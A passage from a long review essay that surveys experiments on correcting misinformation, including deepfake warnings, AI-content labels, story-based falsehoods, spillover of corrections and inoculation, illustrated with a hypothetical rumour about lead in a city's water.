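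Both sides accept that corrections lower belief in false claims about science but usually don't eliminate it. Chan and Albarracín estimate the reduction at d = 0.39, slightly below Simmons's figure because they used a different statistical model. With a reduction of this size, the average person who read a correction would be more doubtful than about 65% of those who did not. Chan and Albarracín add that this may be too small to change attitudes or behaviour.

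Simmons doubts that any of these averages, including his own, mean much, because the studies tested such different things. He advises reading the individual experiments instead. His doubt seems right about the size of the effect, since the same correction to the same fire report worked in some of Connor Desai and Reimers's experiments and not in others, but the direction of the effect is much better established.

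Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis may still be useful for its original purpose. It found that corrections worked better when they were detailed and when the issue was not politically polarised, but the studies it compared may also have differed in other ways. The format of a correction probably matters less than its content. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, compared formats in four experiments and found that the choice made little difference.

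### Time, reminders and backfire

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when people had seen the falsehood several times beforehand, when some time had passed, and when the falsehood came from a credible source. They worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, and came from whoever had spread the falsehood. The best person to correct the claim about lead would therefore be the one who first posted it, but that person may not want to.

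Delay matters partly because of repetition. Repetition raises belief most during the first few exposures, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025). By the time a resident has seen the claim ten times, most of that increase has probably happened.

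There is less evidence on how long a correction lasts, because few researchers test people again later, and the available results differ. Grady, Ditto and Loftus reported in 2021 that warnings on false news stories helped briefly but that partisan bias later returned. Porter and Wood reported more lasting effects of fact-checking the same year, according to a paper that Chan and Albarracín quote.

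A correction's effect can shrink over time for two different reasons. Suppose that belief in the lead claim is 55 without a correction and 25 with one, a difference of 30 points. A month later, the uncorrected group may have half forgotten the claim and fallen to 30, while the corrected group stays at 25. The difference is now 5 points, but the corrected group's belief has not risen. Alternatively, the uncorrected group may stay at 55 while the corrected group forgets the correction and rises to 50. The difference is again 5 points, but here the correction has mostly worn off. Readers can tell these cases apart only if a study reports each group's belief at both times.

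Reminding people of a falsehood they have already seen seems to make a correction more effective and may also make it easier to follow. In the eye-movement study *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, 74 students read faster when the second of two news articles reminded them of the false cause before giving the true one. Without a reminder, people who read more slowly seemed less influenced by the falsehood, although this result was tentative. A reminder may save readers the work of noticing that the two accounts conflict.

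One worry was that corrections would make people believe the falsehood more strongly, especially if it suited their politics. Nyhan and Reifler reported this *backfire effect* in 2010, but later researchers have mostly failed to find one. Van der Linden and colleagues call it fairly rare. Their statement carries some weight because all seven authors had to agree on it, including Albarracín and Swire-Thompson, who were on opposite sides of the dispute over the meta-analysis. The seven do accept that people tend to interpret information in a biased way when it concerns an identity they value. A correction may therefore have less effect on committed partisans, but it is unlikely to make them believe the falsehood more.

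### Warnings on deepfakes

A deepfake is a video in which AI makes someone appear to say or do something they didn't. A warning that a video is fake removes the evidence the video seemed to provide, but it does not refute what the person appears to say. An official in a faked confession might still be guilty. Viewers who accept the warning should therefore judge him as if they had never heard the confession.

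Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched what looked like a secret recording of a fictional local official, John Carter, in a bar. Some saw a deepfake of him admitting to taking a bribe, and in the second experiment others saw a genuine recording of an actor making the confession. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise hid the confession.

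Before the video, some participants read a specific warning that it was a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". These are the results of the second experiment:

| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
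|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Genuine | None | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Genuine | General | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Genuine | Specific (untrue) | 1.29 | 65.8% |
| Confession hidden | None | −0.29 | 10.4% |

The deepfake raised the guilt rating above the control group's by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect, though this is a rough estimate because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

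Disbelief in the warning may explain some of the remaining effect, but not all of it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning said they thought the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. In the third experiment, a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat, and half of the people who accepted that the video was fake believed the confession anyway.

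However, Carter is fictional, and participants may have judged him as viewers judge a character in a film, whom they can call a murderer without thinking that the actor has killed anyone. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out. None of the participants' written explanations suggested this, but people who treated the task as a story might not have mentioned it.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the clip was a deepfake, and that its content was likely to be false, lowered belief in his guilt. But participants who were warned still thought him guiltier than people who had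 not seen the clip did.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The damaging description made the clip seem less reliable and lowered belief in the politician's guilt, but the warning then made less difference. Together, the warning and the damaging description removed only about half of the clip's effect. Spearing and colleagues do not recommend attacking the reputation of people in deepfakes, who never said the words attributed to them. They suggest that the accusation kept its influence because participants had no other suspect to fill the gap in their explanation, as the mental-model account predicts.

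The politician in these experiments was also fictional. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) tests deepfakes of real politicians. According to Petrova's (2026) news report on the study, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, the researchers surveyed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands three times during one week in 2021. Some of the Americans saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had entered the Capitol, and some of the Dutch participants saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration.

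Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but they still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had supported them before. A point-by-point fact-check straight after the video made it even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations. By the end of the week, the harm had largely faded. In *Beyond Credibility* (2025), 802 people also rated a deepfake's credibility as low, yet it left them with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician in it.

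Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fact-checks can repair this kind of damage. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos that suggested a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice harmed an innocent politician's reputation. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes eliminated it. The results may differ from Hameleers's because Dan's viewers thought less of the politician after believing the scandal, so a fact-check could undo the harm by correcting that belief. Few of Hameleers's viewers seem to have believed the speeches, which left little to correct. Nobody has tested this explanation by using both kinds of video in one experiment.

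Dan also found that videos made with ordinary editing did as much damage as deepfakes, while text-only fakes did no substantial harm. AI may therefore matter more for making such videos easier to produce than for making them more persuasive.

### Labels that identify AI-made content

The European Union's AI Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Such a label describes how something was made, not whether it is true. If the water company used AI to write an accurate notice about its March repairs, the notice could carry the same label as an AI-written post about poisoning.

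Such labels have had mixed effects. Clark and Lewandowsky cite Wittenberg and colleagues, who found in 2025 that labelling online content as AI-generated lowered belief in it but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it. They also cite research in which people were just as likely to follow moral advice after learning that a language model had written it. A label may work better alongside a correction. In an experiment described by Spearing and colleagues, a warning that AI systems make mistakes did not by itself reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article, but the warning and a later correction together eliminated that influence.

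Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the untrue warning lowered the guilt rating for the genuine confession from 2.18 to 1.29. The general warning lowered it to 1.49, even though it did not make people significantly more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings for this reason. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, point out that people increasingly use accusations of misinformation to attack mainstream media and political opponents. A politician caught on camera could likewise call a genuine recording a deepfake.

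Labels on some posts may also affect how people judge unlabelled ones. If a platform labelled 150 of the 200 posts about lead in the water, readers might assume that it had checked the other 50 and found them accurate. Researchers call this the *implied truth effect*. Spearing and colleagues cite evidence for it, but also studies in which warnings about AI made people trust both true and false content less. Their participants watched only one video, so the experiments did not test which effect would be stronger in a feed that mixes labelled and unlabelled posts.

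## Experiments on false stories and on whether corrections spread

Most experiments on correction use short falsehoods, like the report of gas cylinders in a closet. But a resident may first hear the water rumour as a story, from the woman whose son fell ill after drinking from the kitchen tap. If stories like hers resist correction more than bare claims do, the averages from experiments on bare claims overstate how well corrections work. A correction that works on one claim might also have no effect on the others that support the rumour. Researchers have tested both possibilities, usually in separate experiments and with much simpler material than a real rumour.

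### Opinions about invented companies

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, compared the two kinds of falsehood directly. They asked 1,500 people online to estimate what percentage of analysts had rated each of four invented companies good rather than bad. Every percentage was equally likely, so the best guess without other information was 50%. Participants then learned how one randomly chosen analyst had rated each company. For two of the companies they saw only the rating. For the other two they also saw the analyst's reasons in a paragraph of praise or criticism, such as that the company had exceptional leaders who made decisions for the long term and had earned people's trust.

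Participants knew there was a 50% chance that the analyst had been talking about a different company. They made one estimate before learning which company the analyst had meant and another afterward. If it was a different company, the analyst's opinion was worthless, whether or not it came with reasons, and the right answer was 50% again. One participant in ten could win $30, and a more accurate estimate gave a better chance of winning.

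After people learned that a bare verdict was worthless, their estimates were still 1.3 points away from 50 in the direction of the verdict. When the analyst had given reasons, their estimates were 4.2 points away. Half the participants read the analyst's words and half watched an AI-generated character speak them. The remaining effect of a verdict with reasons was larger on video (5.2 points) than in text (3.3 points). But the remaining effect of a bare verdict was also larger on video, and the amount that reasons added did not differ significantly between the two formats.

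Musolff and colleagues repeated the experiment several times, partly in case people had overlooked the correction. The table shows how far estimates remained from 50 after people learned that the information was worthless.

| Version of the experiment | People | Bare verdict | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 1,500 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Correction on the same screen as the question | 750 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
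| Participants confirm that they read the correction | 750 | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| No estimate before the correction | 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Participants know beforehand that the information is worthless | 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Neutral description instead of praise or criticism | 750 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The lingering effect appeared even when people knew from the start that the analyst meant another company, so it did not depend on their believing the analyst first and changing their minds later.

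In the last version, the analyst's reasons were plain facts, such as that the company sold software and had offices in several places. The gap between the two conditions shrank to 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Musolff and colleagues conclude that a story has a lasting effect because it is favourable or unfavourable, and that detail alone is not enough. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.7 to 2.4 points, and they found a gap of 2.4 points for praise and criticism in text. Neutral descriptions may therefore have no extra lasting effect, or they may have as much as praise and criticism do.

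Their explanation is *mental simulation*. Reading about trustworthy leaders brings other good companies to mind, and these change the reader's idea of what the company is probably like before she has considered the verdict. When she learns that the analyst meant another company, she discards the verdict but keeps the changed impression, because she doesn't realise it came from the analyst. The mental-model account would not predict this lasting effect, because nothing had happened at these companies that needed explaining.

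To look for signs of simulation, the researchers told 1,000 people that the information they had been given about a company was worthless, then had them talk about the company for at least 20 seconds. Software rated the emotional tone of their voices. People sounded more positive about companies an analyst had praised than about those an analyst had criticised, and this difference was about twice as large when the analyst had given reasons. People who were given reasons also said they could imagine the company more vividly (3.7 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale) and were slightly more confident in their estimates, although those estimates were worse. These results fit the simulation explanation, but they don't show that the vivid impression caused the wrong estimates, because the researchers did not change how much people imagined while keeping everything else the same.

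Some people knew that the analyst's reasons were still affecting them. In two of the experiments, with a total of 2,000 people, the researchers asked afterwards whether participants had used the worthless information. Most of the remaining effect came from those who said they had. Those who said they hadn't were still about one point away from 50, but that was not clearly further from 50 than after a bare verdict.

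There are two reasons to be careful about applying these results to the water rumour. First, the analysts' paragraphs contain opinions but no events, so they are stories only in a loose sense. The story of the woman at the kitchen tap would probably leave a stronger impression, but the experiment tested nothing like it. Second, the correction was unusual because it told people that the analyst had meant another company, not that somebody had made the opinion up. That is closer to learning that a photograph of dead fish is real but comes from another river. The effect that remained after the correction was also small, at four points out of 100, even if it should have been zero.

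The residue might matter more as time passes. *Stories, statistics, and memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) showed that information generally affects people's beliefs less over time, but that this decline is much smaller for stories than for statistics, because people find stories easier to retrieve from memory. The study did not cover corrections, but if the same holds there, the effect of a fact-check that gives the hospital's admission figures could fade sooner than the effect of the story it corrects.

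### Falsehoods that complete a story

A story can also make other falsehoods harder to correct. Hamby, Ecker and Brinberg (2020), in *How Stories in Memory Perpetuate the Continued Influence of False Information*, gave people a story and then false information that was later corrected. After the correction, the false information influenced people's beliefs more if it explained what had happened in the story than if it only concerned the same topic, as the mental-model account predicts.

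Suppose a resident has already heard about the boy in hospital when she reads that a laboratory found lead in the water. To her, the lead explains why he fell ill. A neighbour who never heard about the boy has no illness to explain, and may give up the claim more easily when a checker refutes it. If so, a story that contains nothing checkable can make people more likely to keep believing a claim, even when a checker can easily refute it. This matters for AI-written rumours because a model can produce a story to go with each claim.

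Hamby and colleagues found that the effect was weaker for stories that end badly, and suggest that people care more about getting the facts right when something has gone wrong. According to Willmot, who summarised the work for the British Psychological Society, people can overcome the preference for a complete but false account if they realise that accuracy will help them later, or if the correction offers another explanation. This should help the water company, since the boy's story ends in hospital and residents have good reason to want the truth about their water. But experiments that do find continued influence typically use stories with bad endings too, such as warehouse fires and bus crashes, so a bad ending may weaken the effect but clearly doesn't prevent it.

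### Accusations against a person

Rumours often accuse somebody, and an accusation might be harder to correct if it fits with other things people have heard. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Did he or didn't he?*, with three experiments of about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about a man named John, nearly all dull, such as that he likes to sing in the car. For two of the three groups, one statement was an accusation. Depending on the experiment, it was that John had had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head, or cut down his neighbours' tree. Every group also read a harmless statement that fitted the accusation, respectively that John and his wife had met a marriage therapist, that they had taken the dog to the vet for a head injury, or that he was enjoying a clear river view. One of the groups that read the accusation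 later read a retraction.

The accusations made people like John less. The retractions removed all of that damage in the tree experiment and about four-fifths of it in the affair and dog-kicking experiments. The remaining fifth was statistically significant only for the dog-kicking, which had done twice as much harm to begin with. When the researchers pooled the three experiments, they could not tell whether a retracted accusation leaves a small effect or none, even after adding their four earlier experiments.

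Because every group read the harmless statement, the experiments do not show how much it contributed. But adding one sentence that fits an accusation evidently isn't enough to make people keep believing it after a correction. Whether the accusation fits what people already believe may matter more. Mickelberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read that a patient had schizophrenia or severe depression, then read that the diagnosis was wrong. The diagnosis continued to lower their opinion of the patient, perhaps because it agreed with prejudices they already had. A resident who has distrusted the water company for years would be in a similar position, and we can learn little about her from experiments about John, whom nobody had heard of.

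### Supplying the true explanation

Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, measured how much a causal alternative adds to a correction. In one experiment, 248 students read about a minibus accident in which the first reports described the passengers as elderly. The students then answered six open questions, such as why it had been hard to get the passengers out, and coders counted the answers that relied on the passengers being old.

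Students who read no correction gave 2.7 such answers on average. A vague correction, in which the police revised their information about the passengers without giving details, made no difference (2.8). A correction that named the mistake reduced the average to 0.8, and one that also identified the passengers as schoolchildren reduced it to 0.2. A second experiment, about a burglary, gave broadly similar results. In that experiment, students who read a correction that named the mistake and supplied the right information answered like students who had never read the falsehood.

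A third experiment, with 148 students, tested whether it matters how central the falsehood is to the story. The students read early reports that clogged dryer vents had started a fire at a laundromat and that the fire had spread to a paint store. Some students later read a correction about the cause, while others read one about where the fire had spread. They could choose several answers to each question. The table shows the share of questions for which their answers included the falsehood.

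| What students read | Clogged vents (cause) | Paint store (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither falsehood | 62% | 12% |
| Both falsehoods, no correction | 87% | 37% |
| A correction that named the falsehood | 74% | 12% |
| A correction that named it and gave the truth | 62% | 15% |

Kan and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to discount a falsehood about the cause of an event, because students continued to choose the vents far more often than the paint store. But 62% is also how often students chose the vents when nobody had told them about vents, presumably because vents are an obvious guess when a laundromat burns down. Compared with this baseline, the false cause still had 12 points of influence after students were told it was false, while the false claim about the spread had none. Giving students the true cause removed those 12 points. The mental-model account still predicts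 this pattern, but the effect is much smaller than the raw figures suggest, and with about 19 students in each group it could be partly luck.

For the water rumour, the results suggest that a checker should start with the claims that explain the rest of the story. Readers might fully accept a refutation of the claim about the directors' bottled water and still believe most of the rumour, because nothing else in it depends on that claim. The claim about lead is more important and probably harder to dislodge. If kidney failure hasn't tripled, there is no rise to explain and so no true cause to offer instead of lead. The best replacement may then be an account of where the false figure came from.

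Outside the laboratory, the effect of a good alternative explanation can fade quickly. Horvath, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting campaign misinformation*, studied 1,841 people during the 2017 British general election. They tested a correction to the claim that an influx of EU migrants had put the National Health Service (NHS) under unprecedented pressure and forced doctors to take on 1.5 million extra patients in three years. The correction was an edited fact-check by Full Fact, which acknowledged that EU immigration had cost the NHS about £160 million. New technology and better care had cost about ten times as much, and inflation and rising wages eighteen times as much.

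Participants rated the claim on a five-point scale. Those who had just read the fact-check were more sceptical than the control group by 0.19 to 0.30 points, depending on whether the researchers attributed it to an independent organisation, the left-leaning *Guardian* or the right-leaning *Daily Telegraph*. An average of 16 days later, the differences had shrunk to between −0.02 and 0.06, indistinguishable from zero. People who already believed the claim strongly, or had often heard it, were about as willing to change their minds as others. The main exception was people who had voted to leave the EU, who tended to resist the fact-check when it was attributed to the *Guardian* but not the other two.

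Horvath and colleagues did not include a plain denial, so their experiment can't show whether the explanation strengthened the correction. It does show that an explanation does not guarantee a lasting effect. In Kan and colleagues' experiments, students answered the questions after a break of only about ten minutes.

### Corrections in the form of a story

Corrections might also work better as stories, because people pay attention to stories, remember them and argue with them less. Musolff and colleagues recommend counter-stories for this reason, arguing that a statistical rebuttal does not undo what a false story has made people imagine. They did not test the idea, but Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020), in *You don't have to tell a story!*, had already tested something close to it in three experiments with 2,279 people.

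In one experiment, 770 people read invented news reports. For example, a first article blamed a wildfire on arson, and a second gave the true cause, a rotten power pole that had fallen over. One version of the second article reported the findings of an investigation. The other described how a fire chief inspected the scene, found the pole, noticed the rot and worked out what had happened. People in a pilot study had found the narrative versions more vivid and more like stories, but about equally informative.

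Both versions greatly reduced people's reliance on the arson claim, though a little remained. Neither worked better than the other, whether after a minute or after two days. The researchers calculated that the data were 12 to 18 times more likely if the versions were equally effective than if they differed. This is stronger evidence of equal effectiveness than a nonsignificant difference would be.

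The researchers wondered whether a news report is already so much like a story that correcting it with another story adds nothing, so they tested common myths, such as the belief that stress causes stomach ulcers, on 776 other people. The plain correction explained the evidence that a bacterium causes ulcers and mentioned that the discovery had won a Nobel Prize. The story told how one of the scientists drank a broth full of the bacteria to prove his point. Belief in the myths fell by the same amount with either version. On indirect measures of belief, the stories had a very slight advantage that disappeared when the researchers looked at the immediate and delayed tests separately. The last experiment used controversial claims, because a story might help most when people want to argue back, but stories didn't help there either.

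Giving the true cause and telling it as a story are separate techniques, though people often recommend them together. In the wildfire experiment, both corrections replaced the false cause with the true one and differed only in how they told it. Kan and colleagues instead varied whether the correction included a replacement, and found that including one helped. For the missing March records, the useful part of a reply is the explanation that the company changed its software, along with the files themselves. A profile of the engineer who moved the files would take longer to write and might not persuade any more people. The same reasoning would favor short, plain replies if AI were drafting them.

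These results don't entirely rule out Musolff and colleagues' proposal. The falsehoods that Ecker and colleagues corrected were single details in news reports or one-line myths, and a vivid false story might still need a vivid answer. Testing that would require an experiment that pairs each format of correction with each format of falsehood. The case for counter-stories is a reasonable theory, but the closest direct evidence goes against it.

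### Beliefs about other claims

None of the stories in these experiments is a narrative. Each is an account of one thing (a burning laundromat, a man who may have kicked his dog, an analyst's opinion of a company), so there is no wider belief to measure after a correction. Musolff and colleagues make the same distinction, defining stories as evidence from which people form beliefs and narratives as what organises how people interpret that evidence. To measure spillover, researchers need at least to correct some claims and then ask about others.

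During the covid-19 pandemic, a team of political scientists tested fact-checks on thousands of people in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. Some participants read four unrelated articles, and the rest read four fact-checks refuting the claims that hydroxychloroquine cures covid, that antibiotics cure it, that the Chinese government created the virus as a bioweapon, and that a group funded by Bill Gates had patented it. The fact-checks immediately lowered belief in these claims, by about 45% in Britain, 30% in the United States and 16 to 19% in Canada. When the researchers asked the British and American participants again a month or two later, the effect was gone. Reading the fact-checks a second time lowered belief again but didn't make the change last.

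Participants also rated false claims that the fact-checks had not mentioned, such as that garlic prevents infection or that 5G phone networks spread the virus. Fact-checks detectably lowered belief in these claims in only two of the six rounds in which people read fact-checks, and by about 0.04 points on a four-point scale. Belief in the claims that the fact-checks did address fell five or six times as much. Belief in true claims, such as that hand-washing helps, hardly changed, so the fact-checks did not make people doubt everything.

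The results were very different for one unmentioned claim, that the Chinese government was covering up the virus's escape from one of its laboratories. Belief in it fell in every sample, by 0.19 to 0.44 points, about as much as belief in the claims that the fact-checks refuted. The researchers think this happened because it resembles the bioweapon claim. In both, China had a part in the outbreak and then hid it.

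This result concerns only one claim, which the researchers had not planned to analyse separately, but it suggests that a correction can reduce belief in other claims within the same narrative even when it doesn't affect other claims on the same topic. The garlic and bioweapon claims have little in common except the virus, whereas the bioweapon and laboratory-leak claims belong to the same kind of story. If the water rumour works the same way, refuting the claim about lead might considerably weaken belief that the company deleted its records but have little effect on unrelated health myths in the city.

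The same result shows that spillover can also mislead people, since it helps only to the extent that the neighbouring claims are also false. When the researchers designed their surveys, most experts rejected the laboratory leak. The leak later came to seem more plausible, though the question remained open, so the researchers took it out of their list of falsehoods. So a fact-check about a bioweapon made people doubt the leak, which it had not examined and which might be true. If the water company really had dismissed a chemist for complaining, a good fact-check about lead could make residents less likely to believe that too.

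Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, came somewhat closer to a situation where false posts outnumber corrections. They showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine real Facebook posts about covid, six of them false. Two of the three groups saw user comments debunking four of the false posts, and for one of these groups the comments also linked to a fact-check by a news organisation. The other two false posts had no correction, as would often happen on a real feed.

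The comments lowered belief in the posts they answered by between 1% and 11%, depending on the country and on whether the comments included a link. Only one of the six differences was statistically significant. In Britain, very few people believed the posts to begin with. Belief in the uncorrected false posts did not change significantly, rising by 0.04 points on a four-point scale when the comments had no links and falling by 0.06 when they did. The experiment thus found no sign of the implied truth effect or of useful spillover.

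However, the experiment was very unlikely to detect either. Judging by the p-values that Altay and colleagues report, the margin of error on the uncorrected posts was about ±0.08 points. The comments lowered belief in most of the posts they answered by 0.1 points or less, so there was little effect that could spread to other posts. The researchers also used posts that fact-checkers had rated false, whether or not the posts supported the same account, so they were not testing claims designed to fit together.

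The evidence is mixed on whether correcting one claim in a false story weakens the others, which is the question that matters most for falsehoods written by AI. The laboratory-leak result suggests that when claims fit together, doubt about one will spread to the rest. The mental-model account and Hamby and colleagues' experiments suggest that the remaining claims will fill the gap and protect the story. Both could be true for different people. Someone who has only just heard a rumour might drop all of it when one part fails, while someone who has believed it for months might keep believing it because of the other parts.

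### Attitudes and votes

People who spread a rumour about lead in the water may want residents to distrust the water company, or to vote against the council that hired it, and may not care whether anyone believes the rumour. Experiments on correcting political claims give some idea of whether correcting a false belief also reduces the distrust.

Mickelberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Thorson in which people read a false allegation that a political candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon. Even after a correction, they thought less of the candidate than people who had never read the allegation did, but only when the candidate belonged to the opposing party. People seem able to accept that a charge is false while still taking it as a reminder of why they disliked the candidate.

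Fact-checking a politician's false claims can similarly correct people's beliefs without changing their support for the politician. In 2020, Nyhan and colleagues reported that correcting claims Donald Trump made in the 2016 campaign gave people, including his supporters, more accurate beliefs but did not change what they thought of him. The same year, Barrera and colleagues reported that fact-checks of Marine Le Pen's immigration claims before the 2017 French election improved voters' knowledge but did not reduce their support for her.

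Both results are compatible with the voters being rational. Voters may back Le Pen because they want less immigration, and learning that one of her figures was wrong gives them little reason to want more. A fact-check about immigration also keeps people's attention on immigration, where Le Pen wanted it. Both points apply to narratives in general, because removing one of many reasons for an attitude will not change it much, and a correction has to mention its subject.

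The pandemic surveys and the study by Horvath and colleagues don't help here, because they measured only whether people believed particular claims. Someone in the Horvath study who accepted that wages cost the NHS far more than EU migrants did might still have thought that migrants were the problem, but the study didn't measure this.

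## Experiments on warning people in advance

By the time people see a correction, they may already have used the falsehood to explain something, and in most experiments the falsehood still has some influence after the correction. Psychologists have therefore tried refuting falsehoods before people encounter them. These warnings might also work better against large numbers of falsehoods, because one warning about an accusation or a common trick could apply to claims that nobody has written yet.

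### McGuire's theory of inoculation

The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He worked with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal, which he called cultural truisms. He reasoned that such beliefs are easy to overturn because people have never needed to defend them, just as someone who grew up in a germ-free room would have little resistance to disease. In his experiments, reading a weak attack on a belief together with a refutation protected students' beliefs better than reading more arguments in favour of the belief.

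In McGuire's theory, the warning makes people feel that one of their beliefs is under threat, which motivates them to defend it, and refuting a weakened version of the attack gives them arguments to use later. For example, a leaflet might warn residents that someone may try to frighten them about their tap water, mention the claim that a laboratory found lead, and explain that the laboratory never tested the water.

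People who are warned in advance can read the counterarguments or write their own. *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) reports that both methods work about equally well and that the protection can extend to arguments the warning did not mention. *Countering Misinformation* cites a 2010 meta-analysis that found an average effect of d = 0.43, but that figure covers resistance to unwanted persuasion of all kinds, not only to falsehoods.

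### What the designer has to foresee

An issue-based inoculation warns people about either a single claim or a whole narrative, while a technique-based one warns them about a method of persuasion. The designer must predict which claim, narrative or method people will encounter.

| Aim of the warning | Example for the water rumour | What the designer has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | Someone may tell you that a laboratory found lead. It never tested the water. | The claim itself, before most residents see it |
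| A narrative | Someone may blame the company for every illness and missing record. This is what happened in March. | The accusation, and the events that people will use to support it |
| A technique | Be wary of posts that cite experts without naming them. | The method of persuasion, but not the subject |

A warning about a single claim is the most precise kind, but, as with fact-checks, each claim needs its own, and the warning has to reach people before the claim does. A warning against the narrative could cover all five claims and a sixth that a language model writes next week. In the earlier calculation, five claims that each tripled the odds of a poisoning raised a resident's belief from 2% to 83%. Suppose that a warning leads her to expect such claims whether or not the company is guilty, so that each one multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Five claims would then raise her belief to 13%,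 without anyone checking them. But ten would raise it to 54%, so a warning that weakens each claim can still fail if there are enough claims. The warning would also make her slower to believe a genuine laboratory report.

Warnings about manipulation techniques need the least foresight. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) argues that it can be hard to establish what is true, whereas different falsehoods often use the same tricks. Jon Roozenbeek made the same case for a campaign about refugees, telling reporters that "what you can predict are the techniques" (Promote Ukraine, *Google rolls out campaign against fakes about Ukrainian refugees*). However, the designer still has to predict which techniques the falsehoods will use. A language model can write a false claim about lead in the calm style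 of a public notice, and a warning about emotional language would not help anyone recognise it.

### Warnings about climate misinformation

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports two experiments that tested warnings about misinformation techniques on climate change, a subject where people already had opinions. Cook and colleagues measured people's estimates of the share of publishing climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming, which is about 97%.

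In the first experiment, with 714 Americans, a mock news article gave scientists who reject human-caused warming as much weight as those who accept it. Before the article, some participants read how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public, some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming, and some read both.

| What participants read | Average estimate of agreement |
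|---|---|
| No article | 69% |
| Article only | 64% |
| Warning, then article | 70% |
| The 97% figure, then article | 86% |
| Both messages, then article | 84% |

The warning cancelled the article's effect, but simply stating the fact worked much better, and adding the warning to the fact didn't improve the result. The article did little harm on its own, lowering the average estimate by about five points and having no significant effect on broader attitudes, such as support for climate policy.

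The second experiment, with 392 participants, used stronger misinformation. Some participants read about a real petition in which more than 31,000 people with science degrees rejected human-caused warming. Over 99% of the signatories had no expertise in climate science. The warning used an old cigarette advertisement that cited 20,679 physicians to explain the use of fake experts. It said that people had used similar methods against climate science, but did not mention the petition.

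The petition lowered the average estimate from 55% to 45%, and with the warning it was 52%, but these differences were not statistically significant. The clearer result was that the petition polarised people, making strong supporters of free markets less likely to accept climate change and opponents slightly more likely, and that the warning removed this effect. The warning's example about cigarettes therefore seems to have helped people judge a petition about the climate.

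In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), a petition denying the scientific consensus largely cancelled the benefit of telling people about that consensus, while inoculation preserved up to two-thirds of the benefit. Stating the fact alone may therefore be enough against a vague article but not against a direct denial.

### Warnings that strengthen a later correction

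Inoculation can also prepare people to accept a correction. Buczel and colleagues tested this with 137 people, most of them Polish students, who read short invented reports like the one about the warehouse fire. Beforehand, half read about a debate over banning a food ingredient, then learned that independent research teams had found it safe. This half also received feedback on how much the false alarm had influenced them and an explanation of how misinformation works.

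The warning helped most when the later correction came from someone well informed and impartial, such as the director of an anti-doping committee who cleared a footballer. Participants who had been warned then relied on the falsehood about as little as people who had never read it. When the correction came from the footballer's manager, who knew the facts but had a reason to lie, the warning made no significant difference. If the water company itself denied the poisoning, it would be in the same position as the manager.

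Inoculated participants were also less likely to give answers matching the falsehood when the report had never mentioned it. They may have become more cautious about naming any obvious cause, whether or not anyone had misled them. This could account for some of the benefit, and there is a larger dispute over whether games that teach people to spot fake news have the same problem.

### Games and videos that teach techniques

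The best known of these games is *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes. Players run a fake news operation and try to win followers. They learn six techniques by using them: discrediting opponents, stirring up emotions, polarising groups, impersonating people, inventing conspiracies and trolling. More than a million people have played it.

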